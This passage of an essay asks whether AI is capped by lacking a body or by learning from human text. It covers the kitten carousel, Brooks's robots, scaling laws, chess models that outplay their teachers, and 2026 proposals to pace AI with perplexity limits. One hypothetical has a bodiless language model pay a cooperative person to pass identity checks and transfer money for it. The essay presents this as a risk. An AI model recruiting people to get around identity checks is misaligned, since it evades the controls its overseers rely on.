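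Chollet's definition also takes into account what a learner knew beforehand. GPT-6 Astra had learned from enormous amounts of text and code before it saw its first game, while a human player brings only one lifetime of experience. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch only on ARC puzzles, and it scored 44% on the first test and 7% on the second. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of how little data a learner needs, excluding large language models and systems that rely on huge amounts of artificial data or human-designed shortcuts. Humans may still be more efficient learners overall when prior knowledge is counted, even though machines now learn these particular games in fewer moves.

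Success at short puzzle games also doesn't establish efficient learning elsewhere. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described GPT-6 Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement that OpenAI published. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called the robustness of the model's new ability the key unknown. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would apply the same caution to any single test.

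To measure how close people are to the optimum, researchers would need to know how an ideal learner would play. They could calculate this for a game whose rules came from a known list with known probabilities, as in the guessing game with 1,024 candidates, and compare the best human players with the result. ARC's games have no such list, because their designers want rules that players couldn't have expected.

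## Kittens, robots and simulated creatures: what a body contributes to intelligence

Chollet's premise that a brain needs a suitable body could mean three things, each with different consequences for a machine without a body.

The boldest claim is that a body is part of intelligence itself. Some philosophers hold that thinking includes what an organism does in its surroundings, so someone working out a sum on paper is thinking partly with the pen. If they are right, a program without a body isn't intelligent in the full sense. But that wouldn't limit what the program could achieve, since a vaccine it designed would work whether or not we called the program intelligent.

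A more modest claim is that intelligence can't develop without a body. This would put a ceiling on a system that had never had a body only if nothing else could replace bodily experience. A driver who becomes paralysed still knows the city. A program might similarly copy what a robot had learned, or learn from people's records of what they did.

Or a body may just be useful for some tasks, and the ceiling would then apply only to those. A taxi dispatcher in an office can't lift a passenger's suitcase, but can plan the route and ask the driver to lift it.

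We can't determine from human history which claim is right. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that humans are the only example of general intelligence we can study, so it is hard to separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, count embodiment among the essential ingredients of symphonies and scientific theories, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, but every composer and scientist they could have considered had a body.

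AI systems without bodies can do some very difficult intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But these systems learned largely from text written by people with bodies, so their success doesn't show that intelligence could have developed without bodies.

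### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals have to move themselves to learn to see properly. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk freely, and its movements drove a mechanism that carried the other along a matching path. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

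Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and an apparently deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign that they could.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had just made the kittens timid or inactive. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The same kitten passed the cliff test with its "walking" eye and failed with its "riding" eye, which general timidity can't explain.

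Held's team found a similar pattern in adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to compensate, but those who moved around in a wheelchair did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they propelled themselves.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several found that adults could adapt to distorted vision with little or no movement. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing on a track to kittens that couldn't walk around, and those kittens did learn to recognise the cliff. The original riders may have failed because they were bored. The psychologist Irving Rock had already suggested in 1966 that movement matters only because it lets the animal pick up certain information.

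Even if we accept the original result, it looks more like a delay than a ceiling. In another of the 1970 experiments, kittens that had ridden before they walked took more hours to learn to stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. The experiments support the idea that learners benefit from seeing the effects of their own actions, but a program can see the effects of its actions without a physical body, in a video game or on a command line.

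### People who grew up with severe impairments

Some people who grew up without ordinary senses or movement have excelled intellectually, which suggests that intelligence doesn't need an ordinary body to develop. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Nicholas Saunderson, blind from about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had cerebral palsy and could neither speak nor control his hands. He won a major British literary prize for a book he typed with a stick strapped to his forehead.

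Three people could be exceptions, so evidence from groups is more useful. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and children with the more severe forms never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested about a hundred children and teenagers with the disease in 2002. On average, these children and teenagers reasoned about as well as their healthy siblings.

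Lack of language seems to do more harm. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn language on the usual schedule. Those with no language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting difficulties with it, although their hands and legs work just as well.

These cases are strong evidence that a mind can develop without a full set of human senses and limbs. They can't show that a mind could develop with no body at all, because everyone in them could feel touch and make some movements, and lived among people who responded to them.

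### Brooks's robots

Some engineers reached the opposite view of bodies after watching robots fail. Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s, and its successors sensed a room, built a model of it, planned a route through the model and then moved. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes them as "excruciatingly" slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in specially prepared rooms. They spent most of their computing time perceiving the room and building the model. One robot at Stanford lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

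Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, left out the complete model and connected sensors to movement much more directly. His walking robot Genghis weighed less than a kilogram, according to A History of AI, and had no central brain. Each leg had its own chip and reacted to its own sensors, and walking emerged from the legs' interaction. Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans. It used a laser scanner and simple, slow 8-bit processors (*“Herbert” the Collection Machine*).

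Brooks argued that people spend most of their day on routine activity in a changing world and very little solving problems. In his view, an agent can't build a complete model of the world and doesn't need one, because it can look at the world instead. Some of its intelligence therefore comes from its sensors and its physical contact with its surroundings. Critics thought Brooks was rejecting all internal models, but *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of his work, quotes his reply that partial ones were acceptable.

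The robots' success is good evidence that physical contact can replace a lot of computation in physical tasks, but it is poor evidence about abstract thought, because collecting cans is very different from proving theorems. Brooks himself recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine a body but decided to begin with games and codebreaking, because they "require little contact with the outside world".

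Turing also doubted that a machine could feasibly learn languages, because doing so seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Language models have since learned them from text alone. Evidently, it is easy to overestimate how much a skill depends on a body when every creature with that skill has one.

### Bodies that evolved in a simulation

Brooks built his robots' bodies by hand, so he couldn't measure how much a better body would have helped. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues let the bodies of simulated creatures evolve and measured how quickly each creature learned.

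Each creature had a round head, up to ten limbs and a neural network to control them. A run started with 576 different bodies. Each creature practised for 5 million steps, and its final score counted as its fitness. The program then repeatedly picked four creatures at random, copied the body of the fittest with a small mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs, and removed the oldest creature from the population. The offspring inherited only the body. Its network started from random settings, so it had to learn to move from scratch. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations.

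The team ran this in three environments. One was flat, and another had hills, steps and rubble. In the hardest, the creature also had to push a box across the rough ground to a target.

Within ten generations, the average time the best creatures needed to reach a fixed level of skill halved. In one family line on flat ground, the eighth-generation creature scored twice as high as its ancestor after full training, and matched the ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time. The program never rewarded fast learning. Faster learning seems to have arisen because the bodies that performed best were also more stable and used less energy, which made them easier to control.

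Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new networks to control them on eight unfamiliar tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the hardest environment beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. When training was cut to a fifth, they won on all eight.

In physical tasks, a body can affect both how fast a creature learns and how well it eventually performs. But all the tasks involved moving around or moving objects, so the results don't show whether a better body would help anyone learn algebra. Finding a better body also took a lot of computation. Training 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps each takes 20 billion steps. If a better body then saves each later learner 2.5 million steps, at least 8,000 learners must use it to make up for the search. That is worthwhile for a species, but an engineer might gain more by using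 the same computation to find a better learning method.

Some of the benefit in such experiments can also come from inherited controllers. In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, robots inherited both bodies and controllers, while researchers gave a comparison group random new bodies in every generation. The improvement from learning grew over the generations in both groups, but it grew faster in the group whose bodies could evolve.

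*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) describes the body's contribution as mechanical computation, alongside the neural computation of the nervous system. For example, a springy leg absorbs a bump that a stiff-legged robot would have to measure and correct for. A fast enough computer could calculate the correction, so the spring saves work but doesn't make a new kind of thought possible.

### Can a brain in a vat improve itself?

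The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen used the importance of bodies to argue against an intelligence explosion. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had taken seriously the idea that AI could improve itself to a superhuman level. Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the world through senses and movement, so it can't arise in a closed system, like a brain kept alive in a tank. He thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the Global Brain.

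Heylighen is right that a closed system can't discover facts about the outside world that don't follow from what it already knows. However clever it becomes, it can't work out which of two identical doors hides a reward. But it can get better at anything it can work out from what it already has, as AlphaGo Zero did from the rules of Go. So its ceiling is low in some subjects and very high in others.

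Real AI systems are also not closed, since they read the internet, run programs and talk to people. The amount of information doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and an ordinary one-gigabit network cable carries a hundred times as much. It matters more whether a system can choose what to look at and test its guesses. It can do both quickly in software, but often only slowly in a laboratory.

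Heylighen's conclusion is also less reassuring than his title. He accepts that superhuman intelligence could emerge in a network that includes people. If machines did most of the network's thinking, the people in it might still be unable to control it.

### Bennett's bound

Bennett describes mathematically how intelligence depends on a body. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* starts from the fact that software does nothing until hardware runs it. Bennett argues that treating a mind as pure software repeats Descartes's mistake of separating mind from body.

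In Bennett's theory, a fact is something true in some states of the world and false in others. Any physical system can register only a finite set of facts, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. Suppose a robot has to sort ripe red tomatoes from unripe green ones that are otherwise identical. If its camera records only brightness, and the two colours look equally bright, the robot can only guess. A more intelligent program would not help, but a coloured filter over the lens would make one colour look darker than the other.

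Given a vocabulary, some rules generalise better than others. Suppose the first three ripe tomatoes are all red and all on the left of the crate. "Red" and "red and on the left" both fit, but "red" rules out fewer possibilities, so Bennett calls it weaker. Bennett proves that the weakest rule that fits is the one most likely to work on a larger task, assuming that all the tasks the vocabulary can express are equally likely. The measure of how much a vocabulary allows this is

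ε = max(|*E*| − |*O*|)

where |*E*| is the number of descriptions compatible with a correct rule, |*O*| is the number of correct outputs for the task, and the maximum is over all correct rules. The upper bound on intelligence comes from choosing the vocabulary with the highest ε and then the weakest correct rule within it. The ideal vocabulary would contain every possible fact, so it is out of reach, and even a very large finite one could make the task too slow to compute.

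The theorem doesn't establish Bennett's conclusion that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than other researchers have supposed. It applies to human bodies as much as to machines, and it doesn't show which is closer to the bound. Engineers can add infrared cameras, chemical sensors and memory to a machine, while people are largely limited to the senses they were born with. "Embodiment" here only means being made of something physical, so a server in a data centre is as embodied as a robot. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also questionable, since the tasks we care about are a small and unusual selection.

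### Grounding without a body

When a robot uses the word "cup", its body connects the word to actual cups through a camera and a hand. This connection between symbols and the things or rules they stand for is called grounding. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs grounding and that a body is only one way to get it.

They compare five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and extract four abilities that they think would satisfy all of them:

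- having goals
- predicting what comes next
- understanding cause and effect
- learning from experience.

They argue that prediction can work without grounding, since a program can learn which words tend to follow which others. The other three need grounding, because an agent has to know which states are better and see what its actions change. But the states and actions can be digital. A chess program's symbols connect to the rules of chess, and those rules determine whether it wins.

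Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Someone asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells software, compares what each product earns and drops the worst ones. A cooperative person passes identity checks and transfers money for it, but contributes no ideas.

This shows how little of the work needs a body, but the model still couldn't complete the task without a person to do the physical part. A system without a body may still pose a risk if it can pay or persuade people to act for it.

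Ma and Narayanan say a computer's physical form is irrelevant because any other computer could run the same program and get the same answer. Bennett, however, says performance depends on the hardware and on how it connects to the world. Both can be right, because two computers can get the same answer at different speeds, and a program that steers a car needs its answer before the car reaches the bend.

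Their case is weakest on physical skills. They argue that a system could learn how objects fall from video, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to learn some physical intuition. They also expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies. Lacking a body could therefore limit a system's grasp of the physical world for a long time, even if it sets no ceiling in principle.

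### Does a narrow channel help or hinder thought?

Bodies also limit how quickly minds can share what they know. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) defines an agent's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. An agent with a high factor cannot communicate most of what it computes.

Lawrence divides a desktop computer's 10 billion operations a second by the billion bits it can send each second, which gives a ratio of 10. For a person, he divides roughly 10^18 operations a second by 100 bits a second, which gives 10^16. With Carlsmith's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15, the person's ratio would be 10^13, still a trillion times the computer's. The computer could send a one-gigabyte file in eight seconds, while a person would need two and a half years to speak it.

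The factor depends on which channel we count. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second. With a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, its factor is 2,500. If it could communicate only by writing 100 word fragments a second, at up to 17 bits each, its factor would be about 6 × 10^11, which is much closer to a person's.

Lawrence thinks people make up for their narrow channel by modelling one another in detail. He describes a man who comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. The man knows her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he has understood. The sound carries almost no information, but she can work out what it means because they know each other well.

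Pothos and Widdows mention research suggesting that limited working memory helps people learn complex subjects. Limited communication can also keep people's judgements independent. If a hundred doctors examine a patient separately, their mistakes may cancel out, but if they all hear the first doctor's opinion, they may all repeat the same mistake.

The drawbacks are easier to see. A surgeon with thirty years of experience can pass on only a small part of it before retiring, and every trainee has to learn the rest through practice. If 1,000 people each spend a year studying a different problem, none of them can absorb everything the others learned, whereas copies of a program could.

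Machines can also get the benefits of a narrow channel without being permanently limited to one. Engineers can make a neural network compress information to fit through a small internal layer, or stop copies of a program from seeing one another's answers until each has finished. They can then widen the channel again to share the results. People can restrict what they tell one another too, but they can't raise their limit of about 100 bits a second by much.

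## Language models: can a system trained on human text exceed its authors?

People can put only a small part of what they know into words, and a language model learns mostly from those words. Its developers first train it to predict human text, so we might expect its abilities to level off at or below the writers' own. Whether this happens depends on what the developers do with the model afterwards, and on whether text contains enough material for new ideas.

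### How low prediction error can go

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the token that comes next, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a token given a 1 in 8 chance produces 3 bits of surprise. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to reduce its average surprise over trillions of tokens. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this amounts to training the model to compress text, because the total surprise is almost exactly the number of bits needed to store the text using the model.

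Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise in bits. Suppose that after "The taxi turned", the words "left", "right", "round" and "back" are equally likely. A model that gives each a probability of 25% has an average surprise of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. No model can do better, because nothing in the passage reveals which word comes next. A model that gives "left" 70% and the others 10% each has an average surprise of 2.62 bits and a perplexity of about 6.1. Of its error, 2 bits come from the text's own randomness and 0.62 bits are avoidable. In general,

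average surprise = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

where *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. *H* is the entropy, or randomness, of the text. *D* is the avoidable error, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

Nobody knows the floor for real text precisely. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

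*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the average surprise in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *D* is now the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is their estimate of the text's randomness. Chinchilla, their best-known model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives an avoidable error of about 0.25 nats under the formula. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and estimated the randomness at 1.82 nats.

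Human prediction error is well above this floor. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next token, and the people did worse than even quite small models.

But the floor limits only how well a system can predict a particular body of text, not what else it can do with what it has learned. A small avoidable error can also hide a large difference in ability. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) relates the error to how long a model could pass for a human author. If the avoidable error is 0.01 bits per token, an ideal judge gains 0.01 bits of evidence from each token and needs about 1,000 tokens to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Halving the error doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.

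Liu estimated that scaling up GPT until it could write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP, assuming that error falls with computing power at the usual rate. AI systems have since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, according to Genewein and colleagues. A paper can be useful without being indistinguishable from a human one, so a forecast based on imitation alone can greatly underestimate ability.

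### Why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a page reads "15,251 = 101 × 151". Its writer chose two prime numbers and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that predicts the page from left to right sees 15,251 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but nobody has published a practical way to factorise the product on an ordinary computer.

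This is also true of more ordinary text. Scientists have already seen their results when they write them up, but a perfect predictor would have to work them out from the description of the experiment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gives the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. Predicting the name requires solving the case, which the novelist never had to do because they chose the murderer.

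This shows that predicting text can require abilities humans lack, but training may not teach a model those abilities. If only one token in a million requires factorising, and doing it perfectly saves 10 bits each time, the average surprise per token falls by just 0.00001 bits. Training therefore favours learning such a skill only very weakly, even if the model could feasibly learn it.

A language model may not use a skill it has learned. When a model continues an essay full of mistakes, the best prediction is more mistakes. A perfect predictor of chess games would blunder as often as the players it was predicting, even if it had also learned how grandmasters play.

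### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could do better than the people it learned from, an effect they call transcendence. They trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and two others on games with limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The models learned only to predict the next move, without labels showing which moves were good.

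The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Lichess doesn't use Elo ratings, but its scale is similar, and a lead of 500 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.95 per game. The model with the limit of 1,000 would therefore win nearly every game against nearly all the players it was trained on.

This happened only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its top choice. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, while 30% choose one bad move and 30% choose another. At a temperature of 1, the model copies them and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.1, it plays the best move about 90% of the time, and near zero, almost always. The effect is like a majority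 vote in which the players' different mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a few positions in which the choice of move mattered a lot.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model that imitates its teachers perfectly can't outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature doesn't help when most of the teachers make the same mistake. For the same reason, adding voters may not have helped the crowd that played Kasparov. The third model didn't clearly surpass its 1,500-rated teachers, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games.

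Averaging alone therefore raises the ceiling only modestly. A chess rating of 1,500 is still amateur level, and voting can't produce a brilliant move that hardly any voter would consider.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Natalie Abreu and colleagues (2025), adds two ways for a model to outperform its sources. If one taxi driver knows the north of a city and another knows the south, a model trained on both can follow whichever driver knows the area. It may also be able to combine their knowledge to plan a route across the city that neither could have planned. Abreu and colleagues produced these effects in small models with simulated experts, and found that they depend on how diverse the experts' knowledge is. Since no person has read more than a tiny fraction of what a language model has, combining knowledge seems likely to take models much further than averaging does, though somebody must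 still have written down each part.

### What a verifier adds

Developers can take a model beyond what people have written by training it on its own attempts. They give it a problem and let it produce, say, 16 answers. A verifier, such as the proof checker Lean or a set of software tests, checks whether each answer is right. The training program then makes the steps in successful answers more likely and those in failed ones less likely. This form of reinforcement learning resembles how AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own games.

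Human text contains many wrong answers, usually not marked as wrong, and no answers to unsolved problems. A verifier supplies the missing judgements by checking the model's answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used a verifier to train a model called R1-Zero. During this training the model saw no human examples of reasoning, and its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Later systems have used related methods to prove results that no human had proved.

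A verifier works best when the model already succeeds fairly often. If half the model's attempts succeed, each verdict provides 1 bit of information. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, the average verdict provides about 0.011 bits, and if none succeed, the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the model learned from human text, or on easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

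Some researchers think this dependence sets a ceiling. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as models with it, given enough attempts at each. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. The same year, a team at NVIDIA found in *ProRL* that longer training produced solutions the original model never reached, however many attempts it made.

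Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested, making existing solutions more likely can matter a great deal. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. No step is new to the model, but it can now find proofs it would almost never have completed before, and then learn from them.

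Like self-play, the method is much weaker where results are disputed or slow to check.

### Running out of text

Pretraining needs more and more text, and the supply is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the supply a little, since Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text.

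By Hoffmann's formula, the error due to limited data would be about 0.04 nats per token with 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. A sufficiently large model could therefore get close to the floor before the text ran out, if the formula holds that far beyond the data it was fitted to. But an ideal judge would still need only about 200 tokens to distinguish the model's writing from a human's with odds of 1,000 to 1.

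Models can generate more training text themselves, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a certain rare word. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained on that sample may never use the word, so the word may be missing from the output used to train the next model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decay in 2024 by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

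Developers can largely avoid this by keeping the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that quality held up when they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. A verifier can also filter out wrong answers before they enter the next training set. Genewein and colleagues think data that AI systems generate by acting may make up for a shortage of text fairly smoothly. The data wall therefore seems to limit one training method, and to be a serious limit mainly in subjects where results are hard to check.

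### Can a model form new basic concepts?

Alexander Lerchner, Genewein's colleague at Google DeepMind, has proposed a more fundamental limit called the abstraction barrier. On this view, a system trained on human descriptions of the world can recombine the concepts in them but can't form new basic ones. People had to extract concepts such as "force" and "gene" from experience before they could write about them, while the model gets only the concepts people have already formed. It could then rearrange existing ideas faster than any human and still never make a discovery that requires a new basic concept.

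In a related argument, Ma and Narayanan claim that a program that only manipulates symbols can't generalise beyond its training unless it interacts with something and sees the consequences. Unlike Lerchner's barrier, this objection applies much less to a model that writes programs, runs them and learns from the errors.

Some evidence suggests that machines can form concepts nobody gave them. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained only on sums in clock arithmetic, where numbers return to zero after reaching a maximum. They found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add them by rotation, although its data contained no circles or angles. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then solved more puzzles based on those concepts than before.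 These cases count against the idea that a network can only recombine human concepts. But both systems worked in narrow domains with exact rules, and AlphaZero had a verifier.

A popular thought experiment tests the barrier more directly. Suppose we train a model only on what people wrote before Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, and see whether it can discover the theory. Much of what it would need was already in print. Johannes Kepler had found that the square of a planet's orbital period *T* is proportional to the cube of its distance *r* from the Sun. Christiaan Huygens had published the rule that acceleration in a circle is proportional to *r*/*T*². Replacing *T*² with *r*³ gives *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*², so the planets' acceleration towards the Sun is inversely proportional to the square of their distance.

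The harder idea is that the force holding the Moon in orbit also makes an apple fall. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so by the inverse-square rule its acceleration should be 1/3,600 of 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0027. Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and 27.3-day orbit gives the same answer. A model could do this using only information from books, if it first came up with the idea of comparing the Moon with the apple. Other theories depended on observations nobody had yet made. For example, radioactivity could not have been discovered just by reasoning from 17th-century books.

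The result of such an experiment would be hard to interpret. The main collection of transcribed English books from before 1700 contains more than a billion words, while modern models train on trillions. With 2 billion tokens, Hoffmann's formula puts the error from limited data at about 1 nat, six times Chinchilla's. The model might therefore fail because it could barely write. If it succeeded, critics would look for leaked modern text. Even without a leak, the success might owe something to Robert Hooke and others, who had discussed an inverse-square force before 1687.

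Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test in which a model with no knowledge of anything after 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Researchers have begun to build models for such tests. Michael Hla trained a small one on writing from before 1900 and gave it observations from famous later experiments. It sometimes replied that light comes in definite quantities of energy, which is the starting point of quantum theory, but it was too small to reason reliably. Hla also already knew which observations mattered, and working that out was a large part of the original discovery.

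In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on English text written before 1931, though some later facts leaked in through wrongly dated documents. They showed it a few programs in Python, a computer language invented decades later, and asked it to write others, but it managed only very simple ones. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This shows that a model can use an unfamiliar system after seeing examples, which is easier than inventing one. None of these experiments has reproduced a major scientific discovery, and the models are far too weak for their failures to support Lerchner's barrier.

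### OpenAI and Anthropic on perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to help control how quickly AI advances. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a system to compress a very large body of data, and that developers mainly harness it afterwards. He wants companies to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to pass a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

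OpenAI also published its own measurements for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These are logarithms of perplexity, so if they are in nats, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below 2.2. OpenAI's figures are lower than Chinchilla's partly because they were measured on computer code, which is more predictable than prose. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

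Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor. If it is 0.65, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes two thirds of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same improvement removes only a fifth. We therefore can't use the curve to work out how much further the error can fall, let alone how much more capable a model at the floor would be.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total surprise of 100 nats on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, they score 1 and 0.67 nats per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Researchers can correct for this by measuring surprise per character on a shared text.

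On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, another name for this average surprise, an excellent research tool. But he points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. To show how much this leaves out, he compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

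| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly infers from OpenAI's graph that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, and that pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Ord has asked whether the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

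In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights that newer models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index at the same perplexity. That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved overall. If this holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would have more reason to improve everything the cap didn't cover.

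Kaplan worries about that incentive because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. They still support a limit if a competent third party enforces it, because it would gain some time and companies could improve the rules later.

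Even when a model doesn't cheat, lower perplexity doesn't always mean better answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions by choosing the option they consider likelier. The first assigns the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it gets all ten right with a perplexity of 1.96. The second assigns the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.11.

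Kaplan's post also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is less than 100 times Davidson and colleagues' estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and they had expected GPT-6 to use 100,000 times that estimate. Training this efficient leaves more room to improve models with existing computers. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. These could then design better models even if a cap on perplexity stayed in place.

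## Mathematics: superhuman results without a body or a laboratory

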